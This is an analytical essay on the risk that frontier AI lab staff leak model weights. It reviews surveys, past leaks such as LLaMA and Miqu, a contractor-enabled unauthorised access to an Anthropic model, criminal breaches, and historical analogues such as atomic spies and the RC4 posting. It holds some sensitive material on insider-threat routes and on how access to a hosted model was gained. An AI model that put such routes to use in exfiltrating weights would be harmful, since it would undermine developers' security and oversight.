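Frontier lab employees are hard to survey because they have signed confidentiality agreements and could lose their jobs if an honest answer reached a manager. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, has tried to get around this with an anonymous questionnaire for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents don't have to name their employer. To catch impostors, AIWI includes questions about small details only an insider would know. The questionnaire covers the concerns staff might raise, the barriers to raising them, how companies evaluate them, and the channels for disclosure. AIWI does not list open weights among the topics, but its promised report could show how much staff trust the lawful routes for raising concerns.

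*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported an October 2026 poll by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. In the poll, 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing shares in the company. A marketing firm's poll of "AI workers" is weak evidence about frontier labs, and its percentages may be far off.

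The two fears are still believable, and both would weigh more heavily on a leaker than on someone who objects in a meeting. But if staff do keep quiet, managers will also have a poor idea of how many object to company policy, including the policy on weights.

"Pacing the Frontier", a petition for tools to slow AI development, gives firmer evidence of what lab employees will put their names to. It appeared on 28 July 2026, and that day a GitHub user saved a copy of the public list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The copy lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026).

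Signing carried little risk for an act of dissent, since some of the signatories' own bosses had signed too. Even so, 267 people on the first day's list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. This suggests that few would find it easy to take a much larger risk alone.

The petition was about the speed of AI development, so both supporters and opponents of open weights could sign it. In practice, the aims of slowing development and opening weights conflict. A leak of a leading model would help every rival catch up, and the lab that lost its lead might then be under pressure to hurry. An employee who wants the industry to be able to slow down therefore has a reason not to leak, whatever they think of openness in science.

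By November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their companies to release less. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two labs. They told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees who knew what a release might cause feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

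Two dozen sources are not a representative sample, and people worried about safety are more likely to call a reporter than people who are content. But these employees distrust their executives much as an openness advocate would, and their distrust has led them to the opposite conclusion, that the company will release the model too soon. An insider who thinks this may leak documents or go to a regulator, but has no reason to publish the weights.

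### Who joins a closed lab, and who stays

Surveys of the whole field probably overstate support for open weights inside the labs because, as Zhang and her colleagues noted, technical researchers can choose organisations that match their values. Anyone who has joined Anthropic knew that it had never published a model's weights and was at least willing to accept that policy. Many will have agreed with it.

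Researchers who feel strongly about openness can work outside the closed labs. The number of organisations making open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number making closed ones, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. Public campaigns for openness also tend to be based outside the closed labs. The signatories near the top of Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which called openness "an antidote, not a poison", include people from Columbia, Berkeley, Stanford, Mozilla itself, and the open-model developers EleutherAI and Mistral. That may partly reflect whom the organisers asked first, and closed-lab employees who agreed with the statement might have thought it unwise to sign.

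This kind of selection could greatly reduce the share of a closed lab's staff who favour open models. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of researchers favour open models and are a third as likely as the rest to join a closed lab. They would then make up a third of its recruits. If half of them later left and everyone else stayed, they would make up a fifth of the remaining staff.

A fifth is still a lot of people at a large company, but most of them would be mild supporters of openness. People who vaguely prefer open models will often accept a well-paid job at a closed lab, while those who think withholding a model is a serious wrong are much more likely to refuse the job, or to leave when the conflict becomes too uncomfortable. This self-selection should remove a larger share of potential leakers than of people who would tick "agree" in a survey.

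Some openness advocates will still join closed labs. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a researcher who wants to work on the most capable systems may accept secrecy. Others may join hoping to change the policy from inside. Opinions also change after people are hired. An engineer who hadn't thought about open weights before joining may come to care about them when a government cuts off colleagues abroad, as happened with Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026.

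The surveys also miss many of the people who matter most for a leak, because Zhang's team and O'Donovan's both found their respondents through published papers. The engineers who run a lab's storage systems and the contractors who maintain its servers may have better access to the weights than most scientists, and many of them will never have written a paper. They may not share the scientists' attachment to openness, or have chosen their employer with its release policy in mind. O'Donovan and colleagues also warn that outsiders may hear less from AI researchers as companies with an interest in secrecy come to dominate the field.

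### When the rules change after people have joined

Selection works only if people know a lab's terms when they accept the job. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have tightened their publication rules since 2023, so researchers who had joined a lab where they could publish came under stricter rules after they arrived.

OpenAI published far less technical detail about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. Stoltz and colleagues recount that independent researchers built their own version of GPT-2, called OpenGPT2, from the company's technical reports alone. No one could have done the same with the GPT-4 report.

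The replica also shows why a lab that wants to keep its weights private may come to restrict its papers too. A well-funded rival can use a detailed paper to train a similar model, so a company can lose much of its lead through its scientists' publications even if its weights never leak.

Mistral began in mid-2023 as an open-source lab, but in early 2024 it decided not to release its new model, Mistral Large, openly. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says critics doubted that such shifts by AI companies had as much to do with safety as with protecting their market value. Mistral kept some commitment to openness and signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights. But an employee who had joined for the original mission could fairly have felt that the company had moved away from it.

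Changes like these leave closed labs with staff who would not have applied to one, and give them a specific grievance that people who accepted secrecy from the start do not have. Some leave in response, and each year recruits who knew the rules when they joined make up more of the staff. The risk from any one change should therefore be highest soon after it and then decline.

Stricter publication rules are more likely to lead to a leak of ideas than of weights. A researcher whose manager blocks a paper loses credit for the work, and perhaps the chance of a university post later. Publishing the weights anonymously would be no substitute for publishing the method, because it would earn the researcher no credit. An angry researcher can instead talk to friends at other labs, or take the idea to the next job. Zhang's results are consistent with this. The rule that authors must always describe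 their methods had nearly four times as much support as the rule that they must always share the model, so a ban on papers violates the more widely supported norm.

The labs may soon restrict access to their models further. Mills describes a proposal for labs to keep their best models for internal use. If Anthropic or OpenAI adopted it, staff who had accepted a closed model that anyone could pay to use would be working on one that the public could not use at all. Many of them might welcome the change, since some employees are asking for it on safety grounds. However, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Staff who fear concentrated power would object to this policy far more strongly than to the current rules on papers.

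## Leaks of model weights so far

No frontier lab employee is publicly known to have leaked weights on principle. The weights of several models have leaked, but in the best-known cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, one of whom was probably the source. Approved researchers and customers' staff also count as insiders, but they had less to lose than a lab's own employees, and the developer had been willing to share the models they held.

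### LLaMA, March 2023

In late February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that Meta invited researchers, government officials and members of civil society to apply for access. Meta sent the model files to the applicants it approved, instead of letting them use the models through its own servers. Each of them therefore had a complete copy, with only Meta's terms of use to stop them from passing it on.

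The arrangement lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to a Verge report quoted in Future Timeline's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove.

Nobody has publicly identified the poster. They were most likely an approved applicant, since Meta was sending out copies that week, but they could also have got the files from an applicant or worked at Meta. The best clue to a motive came afterwards, when someone submitted the torrent link as a proposed change to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, mocking the application process, as Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported.

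The prank suggests irritation with a company that offered a model to researchers but made them fill in a form to get it. The prankster might have sincerely believed in open science or only wanted attention, and may not have been the leaker. The LLaMA leak could have been principled, but there is too little public evidence to tell.

Meta did not deny the leak when the magazine Vice asked about it, Boughedda wrote for Investing.com. A spokesperson defended the policy of sharing models with researchers, who could help evaluate and improve them. Later in March, Meta got GitHub to take down a project that helped people download the weights, but the torrent kept circulating.

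Some critics blamed Meta more than the leaker. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea" and told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before it shared the model. It is hard to say whether Ladish was right about the spam, because within months spammers could choose among several open models of similar quality.

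Hobbyists quickly used the weights. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop, and much of the later work on running language models at home grew out of this software.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a better successor, for anyone to download and most businesses to use. It is unclear whether the leak influenced that decision. Meta earned its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so it had less reason than OpenAI to keep them closed. If the leaker wanted the public to have a model like LLaMA, the leak achieved this about four and a half months sooner than Llama 2 would have.

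### Miqu, January 2024

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and word of it spread on 4chan. Some people guessed that the French company Mistral had made it. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, they wondered whether Mistral was covertly leaking its own model, since it often released models without an announcement, or whether an employee or customer had leaked it without permission.

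Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The company had hurriedly built the model by further training Meta's Llama 2, so that it could start working with a few selected customers.

The leaked copy was quantised, meaning Mistral had rounded the weights to shorter numbers. This makes the file smaller and lets the model run on cheaper machines, usually with a small loss of quality. The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company recognise its own model or tell which customer received a copy. Mensch did not say how Mistral had traced the leak, but the watermark may have helped.

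Mensch's description of the employee as "over-enthusiastic" is almost all the public knows about the motive. It could mean that the employee admired open models and thought everyone should have this one, or that they wanted to show off a secret. Mensch may also have been tactful because his young company hoped to keep the employee's firm as a customer. Nothing in his account suggests that the employee was paid. Miqu is probably the closest known case to a principled leak of a commercial model, because an insider clearly leaked it and money doesn't seem to have been the reason.

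Mistral reacted mildly. Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model, and VentureBeat reported that he left a comment on the page suggesting the uploader might credit Mistral. The company had little reason to worry about the leak of an old model, since it had built its name on publishing weights and had better models on the way. No public evidence links the leak to Mistral's decision a month later to keep Mistral Large closed.

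The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most of the first tests by users. On one benchmark it came second only to GPT-4. A customer's employee was therefore able to give the public something close to the best open model available, using a compressed copy that the developer considered out of date.

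### Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022

The dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5 was about who had the right to publish it. Several organisations built Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. Stability AI paid for much of the computing, but its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* named Patrick Esser of Runway, a company that makes video-editing tools, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, a university, as the leaders of the work. Runway therefore had the weights lawfully.

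Stability AI released the early versions of Stable Diffusion to researchers first and then, in August 2022, to the public. It was slower to release version 1.5, and Daniel Jeffries, then its chief information officer, explained that regulators and members of the public had asked the company to do more to prevent illegal uses. Runway released the model without waiting for Stability AI. The page history of RunwayML's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022) shows that it went up on Hugging Face on 20 October.

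Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face handled the request publicly in a discussion thread titled *Legal issue(s)* on Runway's page. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied there that his company had not breached anyone's rights, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. A commenter then reported that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's head, had said on the chat service Discord that the request had been "reversed". The warning on the page disappeared. One angry commenter called Runway's version a "pirated copy".

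Runway had principled and commercial reasons to publish. Valenzuela presented the release as part of the company's mission to put creative tools in more people's hands. But the public associated Stable Diffusion with Stability AI, and publishing the new version reminded people that Runway had done much of the research.

Runway acted openly as a company, and Stability AI withdrew its objection, so this was not a principled leak by an individual. Neither company has made public any agreement about who could publish the model. The episode still matters for the risk of leaks because it shows how authority can become unclear when partners build a model together. An engineer at one partner might sincerely believe they are entitled to publish a model when another partner would consider it theft.

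Runway later took its page down but could not stop others from sharing the model. The Hugging Face user ZXC172 has posted a copy in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, describing it as an archival re-upload of a model now several generations out of date.

### An employee who took secrets for gain

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is the best-known employee of a leading AI company to have stolen its secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the US Justice Department, Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than a thousand. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train and run large AI models. The charges did not concern any model's weights.

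Ding stood to gain a great deal. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he then founded his own AI company in China. Prosecutors also cited his application to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government, in which he said he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

Although that sounds a little like the complaint that American companies shut other countries out, Ding used the secrets to build a business, and there is no sign that he would have taken them without expecting something in return. The case is much better evidence about theft for money and status than about principled leaks.

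Ding's case does show that an employee with ordinary access can take valuable material for a long time before anyone notices. Google discovered what Ding was doing only in late 2023, about a year and a half after he started. A frontier model's weights would be harder to copy unnoticed because the files are so large.

Closer vetting of employees might have uncovered Ding's outside interests. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting of people with sensitive access among the measures on which governments and labs should cooperate. Vetting would be less useful against a principled leaker, who may have no suspicious payments or contacts and whose belief in openness is common among trustworthy researchers.

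### Using Claude Mythos Preview without holding its weights

A group of people used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation, but they did not obtain its weights. A handful of people in a private Discord chat began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report of the incident. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company, and guessed where Anthropic was hosting the model.

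Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to Bloomberg, the group had been using Mythos for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared.

Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people using the model on someone else's servers and does not mention anyone copying its weights, although the headline called this a leak. Anthropic could therefore still cut off the group's access once it found the route they had used, whereas Meta could not stop people who had downloaded LLaMA from using it.

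The group was apparently not motivated by openness either, and curiosity is a simpler explanation. People who think everyone should have a model would probably share it, or at least announce that they had it, but this group kept its access to itself.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the incident "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the companies Anthropic had selected probably had access to Mythos. If Anthropic had sent those companies copies of the weights, as Meta did with LLaMA, one person could have made the model permanently public. Anthropic let them use the model without giving them the weights, which may be why such a wide release led to some unauthorised use but no reported loss of weights.

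### Criminal breaches in 2026

The thefts AI companies have disclosed more recently were committed by outside criminals. In May 2026, a group called TeamPCP stole about 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral traced the breach to a contaminated software development kit, a package of tools for programmers, and said its core systems were unaffected. When someone offered Mistral code for sale in September, the company denied a new breach. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, noted that the material looked much like what had leaked in May.

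TeamPCP threatened to publish because it wanted money. So the public release of a file, including model weights, doesn't show that whoever took it believed in openness.

A breach at Fireworks AI came closer to a theft of weights. Fireworks runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers, including the coding company Cursor. In October 2026 attackers got in twice, once with the company's internal credentials and once through an outside cloud provider. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the attackers reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts. Yang (2026), in the Chinese-language report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, says more plainly that the exposed data included the unfinished weights of a few customers' models.

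Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks attributed the first attack to a criminal group seeking money. The company linked its breaches to a wider series of attacks in which criminals hijack companies' paid access to language models and resell it. The attackers may have come across the unfinished models while looking for something easier to sell. The models were probably customers' adaptations of existing open-weight models, and there is no report that anyone has published them.

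### How many leaks have there been?

Two authoritative publications appear to disagree about whether model weights have been leaked or stolen. RAND wrote in 2024 that there was "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. But Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

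Both can be right because they are counting different things. RAND was counting models whose weights had permanently left their developers' control, however that happened, and its two examples are LLaMA and Miqu. In each case the likely source was someone who had received a copy with the developer's permission and then broken the conditions, which in everyday language is a leak. Theft more naturally means taking weights without any right to hold them, for example by breaking into a lab's systems, and neither LLaMA nor Miqu clearly fits that description.

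RAND's "arguably" is sensible, because neither model was quite at the frontier. Meta had reported that its largest LLaMA model was competitive with the best from Google and DeepMind, but OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak. Miqu did unusually well in tests, but it was an old model, and GPT-4 had been out for ten months by then. A stricter count, limited to a lab's best closed model, would include no confirmed leaks.

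A broader count would include more cases. In October 2022 hackers broke into NovelAI, a small company whose models write stories and draw pictures, and its image model was soon circulating online. The company confirmed the breach. This looks like a theft of weights by any ordinary definition, so the statement by Bengio and colleagues makes most sense if it refers only to leading general-purpose models, the subject of their report. The Fireworks breach happened after their cut-off date and also involved lesser models.

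None of these counts includes an employee who took weights from a frontier lab out of conviction. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu might have acted on principle, but LLaMA's leaker was probably an outside researcher, and Mensch said Miqu's leaker worked for a Mistral customer.

### Why the known sources were outsiders

The simplest explanation is that outsiders had copies of the weights and faced few controls. Meta sent LLaMA to people it had never met, who kept the files on university computers and other machines Meta did not run. Mistral's early customers could run its model on their own hardware. A developer can limit what its own staff do with a file and record who opens it, but it has to trust outside recipients to do the same.

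Outsiders also had less to lose by leaking LLaMA than Meta's own researchers, who would have risked well-paid jobs, valuable shares and the trust of colleagues. An academic who leaked it mainly risked losing access to Meta's next model, and could hide among all the other people Meta had approved.

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks were also easier to see as harmless. Meta was already giving LLaMA to researchers around the world, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model behind Miqu "quite openly". Someone who leaks a model like that may feel they are only skipping a formality. It would take much stronger conviction to leak a model that its developer had kept entirely private because it could help people attack hospitals or banks.

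These differences make the known cases a poor guide to how a frontier lab's staff would behave, but they are more informative about the lab's partners. OpenAI's models run in Microsoft's data centres, and Anthropic's run on Amazon's and Google's clouds, so some of the partners' staff who maintain those systems may be able to access the weights. Unlike Mistral's early customers, these partners are large companies that have invested heavily in the labs and would lose a great deal from a leak.

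### What the public may not know

The record is bound to include a larger share of the leaks in which someone posted the weights online, as happened with LLaMA and Miqu, than of private handovers. Even a lab that discovers a handover may prefer to settle the matter privately with the employee, particularly if it is raising money or negotiating with a government.

Gekker and colleagues found that experts were concerned about this lack of information. They consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists from AI companies, government and research, who ranked better sharing of threats and incidents as the second-highest priority in AI security, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. The experts wanted dedicated channels through which labs could report incidents to one another and to officials. Without these channels, even a well-informed security team may not know about incidents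 at other labs.

The gap matters less for someone who leaks on principle to make a model public. Someone who posts a frontier model's weights wants people to use them, and users would recognise an unusually strong model within days, as they did with Miqu. An employee is therefore very unlikely to have publicly released a leading lab's best closed model unnoticed. The absence of known private handovers is much weaker evidence that none has happened.

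Failed attempts are also missing from the record. If a lab stopped an employee who had started to copy a model, or an employee decided to leak and then lost their nerve, the public probably wouldn't hear of it. So the known cases can't show whether frontier labs have avoided principled leaks because hardly any of their staff want to leak, or because those who do can't get the weights out.

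## Scientists who gave away withheld technology on principle

People in other fields have given away technology that a government or company was withholding, for reasons that resemble the arguments for open models. Theodore Hall feared that one country would have too much power, John Gilmore wanted researchers to be free to publish, and Abdul Qadeer Khan resented the nuclear privileges of richer countries. Historians and journalists have worked out much of what these people had access to, how long they went unnoticed and what effect they had.

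### Hall, Fuchs and the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, hired Hall when he was an 18-year-old student at Harvard. He arrived at its weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, in January 1944, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. He worked there on the plutonium bomb, which used ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium until a chain reaction started, a method called implosion.

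Late that year Hall met his old roommate, Saville Sax, in New Mexico and gave him a written description of implosion. Sax took it to a Soviet officer in New York, and Hall passed on more details twice in 1945. This account comes from a book by Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, which Associated Press' *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* summarised in 1997. In written statements to Albright and Kunstel, Hall admitted no specific act of spying, but he explained that he had worried in 1944 about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons", especially if a depression followed the war.

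Hall was 71 by then and had good reason to present his motives favorably. But his wife recalled that he had told her much the same in 1947, long before anyone accused him in public. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* quotes her as saying he had feared that the United States might become "a very reactionary power" and use a monopoly to dictate to the world. Neither account mentions payment, and Hall approached the Soviets himself.

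Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who became a British citizen, also volunteered. He offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1942 and spied until 1949, according to The National Archives in London. A Soviet report quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* described him as a "devout Communist" whose only financial reward was occasional gifts. Fuchs therefore acted on conviction too, though his was largely loyalty to a movement led from Moscow, while Hall described wanting a balance between two powers. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since either would explain why Hall kept passing on information after the war, when he was at the University of Chicago.

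In an extract from his 1950 confession, published by The National Archives as *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs says he first thought he would tell the Russians only that work on the bomb was under way. He ended up giving them detailed information about it. A person who means to reveal a little may find it hard to stop, particularly once an intelligence service is asking for more.

Fuchs also had far more to give than Hall. He was a senior theorist who had helped develop implosion, and Hans Bethe, who led his division, told the FBI that Fuchs knew as much restricted information as anyone. Fuchs hardly needed to ask questions to find out what was going on. Bethe had never suspected him, and said after the arrest that he no longer knew whom he could trust.

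Neither man had a lawful way to achieve what he wanted. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, and both refused. Hall, a junior physicist of 19, had no better chance of persuading them. He could have left, as his colleague Joseph Rotblat did that winter after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. But resigning would have done nothing to end an American monopoly, so it would do little to satisfy someone who objected to the monopoly itself.

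American codebreakers in the Venona programme exposed both men by reading wartime Soviet telegrams. The British arrested Fuchs in February 1950, about eight years after he started spying. The arrest "sent shock waves" through an Anglo-American atomic partnership already strained by American reluctance to share, according to the History of Government blog's *What's the context* (2020). Fuchs's conviction rested entirely on his confession. The FBI began pursuing Hall that April, more than five years after his first leak. Its agents questioned him in 1951, but he did not confess and prosecutors never charged him, according to the Nuclear Museum.

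The Soviet Union tested its own bomb just 49 months after the first American test. Historians have long credited spies with some of that speed, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Fuchs probably deserves most of that credit. Hall's reports were still useful because Soviet scientists could check them against Fuchs's, and two independent sources are much harder to dismiss as a trick.

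People still disagree about whether Hall made the world safer. His defenders think a Soviet bomb discouraged the United States from using its own again, for instance in Korea. His critics reply that the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South. Hall could not have known in 1944 which effect would be larger, and he gave the design to one of the most brutal governments in the world.

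### How common spies were at Los Alamos

*Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) names four Soviet spies who worked at wartime Los Alamos: Hall, Fuchs, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the laboratory's staff at "a couple thousand people at most" at any one time. Four spies among 2,000 people is one in 500, over about three years.

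The true rate was probably lower, because staff came and went. The Manhattan Project had about 125,000 workers at its peak but hired more than 600,000 in all, though turnover was highest among construction workers. The Los Alamos figure also comes from a graph of contractors' employees, so it may leave out soldiers such as Greenglass and Seborer. If 4,000 people passed through the laboratory, the rate would be one in 1,000.

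The number of known spies has only risen. Until 1995 the public knew of just Fuchs and Greenglass. That year the US government released the Venona telegrams, which identified Hall. The FBI learned about Seborer in 1955, but his story stayed in its files until Klehr and Haynes pieced it together more than sixty years later. There may be a fifth spy whom nobody has found.

Only some of the four resemble principled leakers. Greenglass was recruited by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Seborer left no known explanation for his spying, but he came from a family of committed communists, several of whom had links to Soviet intelligence. Fuchs was already a spy when he arrived. As far as anyone knows, only Hall decided on his own to leak while working at Los Alamos. Counting only Hall, the closest match to a principled leaker, gives a rate of one in 2,000, and including Fuchs makes it one in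 1,000.

An estimate for AI labs can start from these rates, but the circumstances at Los Alamos were unusual. The Soviet Union was then an American ally, so helping it felt less like treason than it would have a few years later. The Communist Party also supplied Soviet intelligence with sympathisers and couriers. People who campaign for open models have petitions and conferences but no such network, so an engineer who wanted to hand over weights would have to find a recipient alone, unless a foreign intelligence service approached the engineer first.

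The number of leakers is also a poor measure of the damage. Seborer worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators, and a test director who wanted him back called him "extremely valuable". But according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer*, he had only a limited view of the project, and Fuchs could have told the Soviets far more.

### A cipher paper that Xerox would not publish

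In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, wrote a paper describing two new ciphers, which scramble messages so that only someone with the key can read them. He also described a hash function, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint that people can use to check whether the file has been altered. The standard American cipher was slow on ordinary computers because IBM had designed it for special hardware. Merkle designed his methods for software and reported that the ciphers could encrypt 4 to 8 megabits a second on a workstation.

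Xerox showed the paper to government officials while seeking an export licence, and then decided not to publish it. Its executives said the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had asked them not to. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, reported both accounts and a Xerox vice president's claim that the decision was a business matter and "had nothing to do with N.S.A. pressure".

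Merkle had already given copies to several colleagues for comment. One of them, troubled that the NSA had restricted the paper, passed it to Gilmore, an independent computer consultant in San Francisco. In July Gilmore sent it over a computer network to more than 8,000 sites around the world. The unnamed reviewer was therefore the insider in this case, since Gilmore had no obligations to Xerox.

Gilmore published under his own name and gave his reasons. He wrote that Xerox had distributed Merkle's paper for months without conditions, and that the work was neither classified nor government-funded. He believed that good encryption would protect privacy and make computer viruses harder to write (Gilmore (1989), in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*). He also offered printed copies for $10, a price that does not suggest a profit motive.

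There were lawful ways to release withheld work, and Gilmore seems to have used one. He faced no criminal charges, and Xerox said it would not sue him. The NSA's review of papers was voluntary, so Xerox could have changed its mind at any time. Researchers had also won concessions by protesting, as the outcry over a 1977 government secrecy order on an encryption device led to the voluntary review system.

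Gilmore wrote that he was acting out of courtesy to Merkle, who "would like to see it released and used", but Merkle then wrote to the sites that had received the paper to say he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. People who release someone else's work in the name of science may go against the wishes of the scientist as well as the company.

Gilmore probably made Merkle's ciphers public only about a year early, since Merkle presented them at a conference the following year. Other cryptographers soon found weaknesses in the hash function, which supports Gilmore's view that such work needs outside scrutiny.

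### The anonymous posting of RC4

Five years later, an unknown person published code for RC4, a cipher that RSA Data Security had kept secret. Ron Rivest had designed RC4 for the company, which licensed it to Microsoft, Apple and others. On 9 September 1994 the person used an anonymous forwarding service to post the code to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts. The poster wrote that the code worked with RSA's own products but gave no reason for posting it.

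The best clue to the poster's motive is the choice of audience, since many cypherpunks believed everyone should have strong encryption and be able to inspect it. The poster asked for no money and could not claim credit. But the motive could also have been a grudge against RSA or enjoyment of a technical feat.

It isn't clear that an insider was involved in posting the RC4 code. RSA would show the code to anyone who signed a nondisclosure agreement (Dr. Dobb's Journal, *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, 1994), so many people outside the company had lawful access. King (1994), in *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat*, assumed that one of them had broken the agreement. Gilmore thought it more likely that someone had reconstructed the cipher from publicly sold software. He noted in *RC4* (1994) that RSA would recognise its own programming style and had not said that the posted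 code matched it.

RSA called in the FBI and the customs service, but nobody has publicly identified the poster. RC4 was soon on sites around the world, and the company could not withdraw it. Existing users lost no protection because a well-designed cipher stays safe as long as its key is secret, even when people know how the cipher works. Some customers had suspected that RC4 had a hidden back door and could now see that it did not.

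Outsiders started testing the cipher at once, and within a week Jenkins (1994) reported small statistical biases in its output. Researchers later found more serious ones, and in 2015 internet engineers banned RC4 from secure web connections. Secrecy would have delayed much of that work.

Rivest and RSA had planned to give away the code for his next cipher, RC5, for non-commercial use. After the posting, Dr. Dobb's Journal reported that they were considering a patent and higher fees, partly because of the RC4 affair. A patent would still have made the design public, so RSA was becoming stricter more about payment than about secrecy.

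### Khan and the Dutch centrifuges

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in 1972. FDO worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that was developing centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the form that reactors use. Higher concentrations can fuel a bomb. David Albright writes in *Peddling Peril* that Khan's clearance covered only low-level Dutch information, but that colleagues liked him and ignored the limit. In 1974 FDO had him help translate German documents at Urenco's Dutch plant, where he saw designs for several of the consortium's best machines.

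India tested a nuclear device that May. In September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, saying that the country's survival was at stake and offering his help. He was soon sending secret designs and lists of suppliers to a Pakistani diplomat in Brussels. Urenco officials later speculated that Pakistan had recruited him before he wrote the letter. A Dutch inquiry in 1979 thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him at FDO.

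Dutch officials grew suspicious in the autumn of 1975, about a year after the letter, and FDO moved him to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan that December. The Dutch government did not try to find out what he had taken or warn Britain or Germany. The consortium's members did not agree to review security until June 1979, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard (1979)).

A victim embarrassed by a leak may help to hide it. Frits Veerman, a colleague who reported Khan, fared worse than Khan did. Dutch authorities arrested Veerman, questioned him for three days and told him to keep quiet, according to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article from the SP, a Dutch political party. A court later sentenced Khan to four years in prison in his absence, but he won on appeal. The government published the original report of the inquiry into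 Khan only in 2005 (Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005)).

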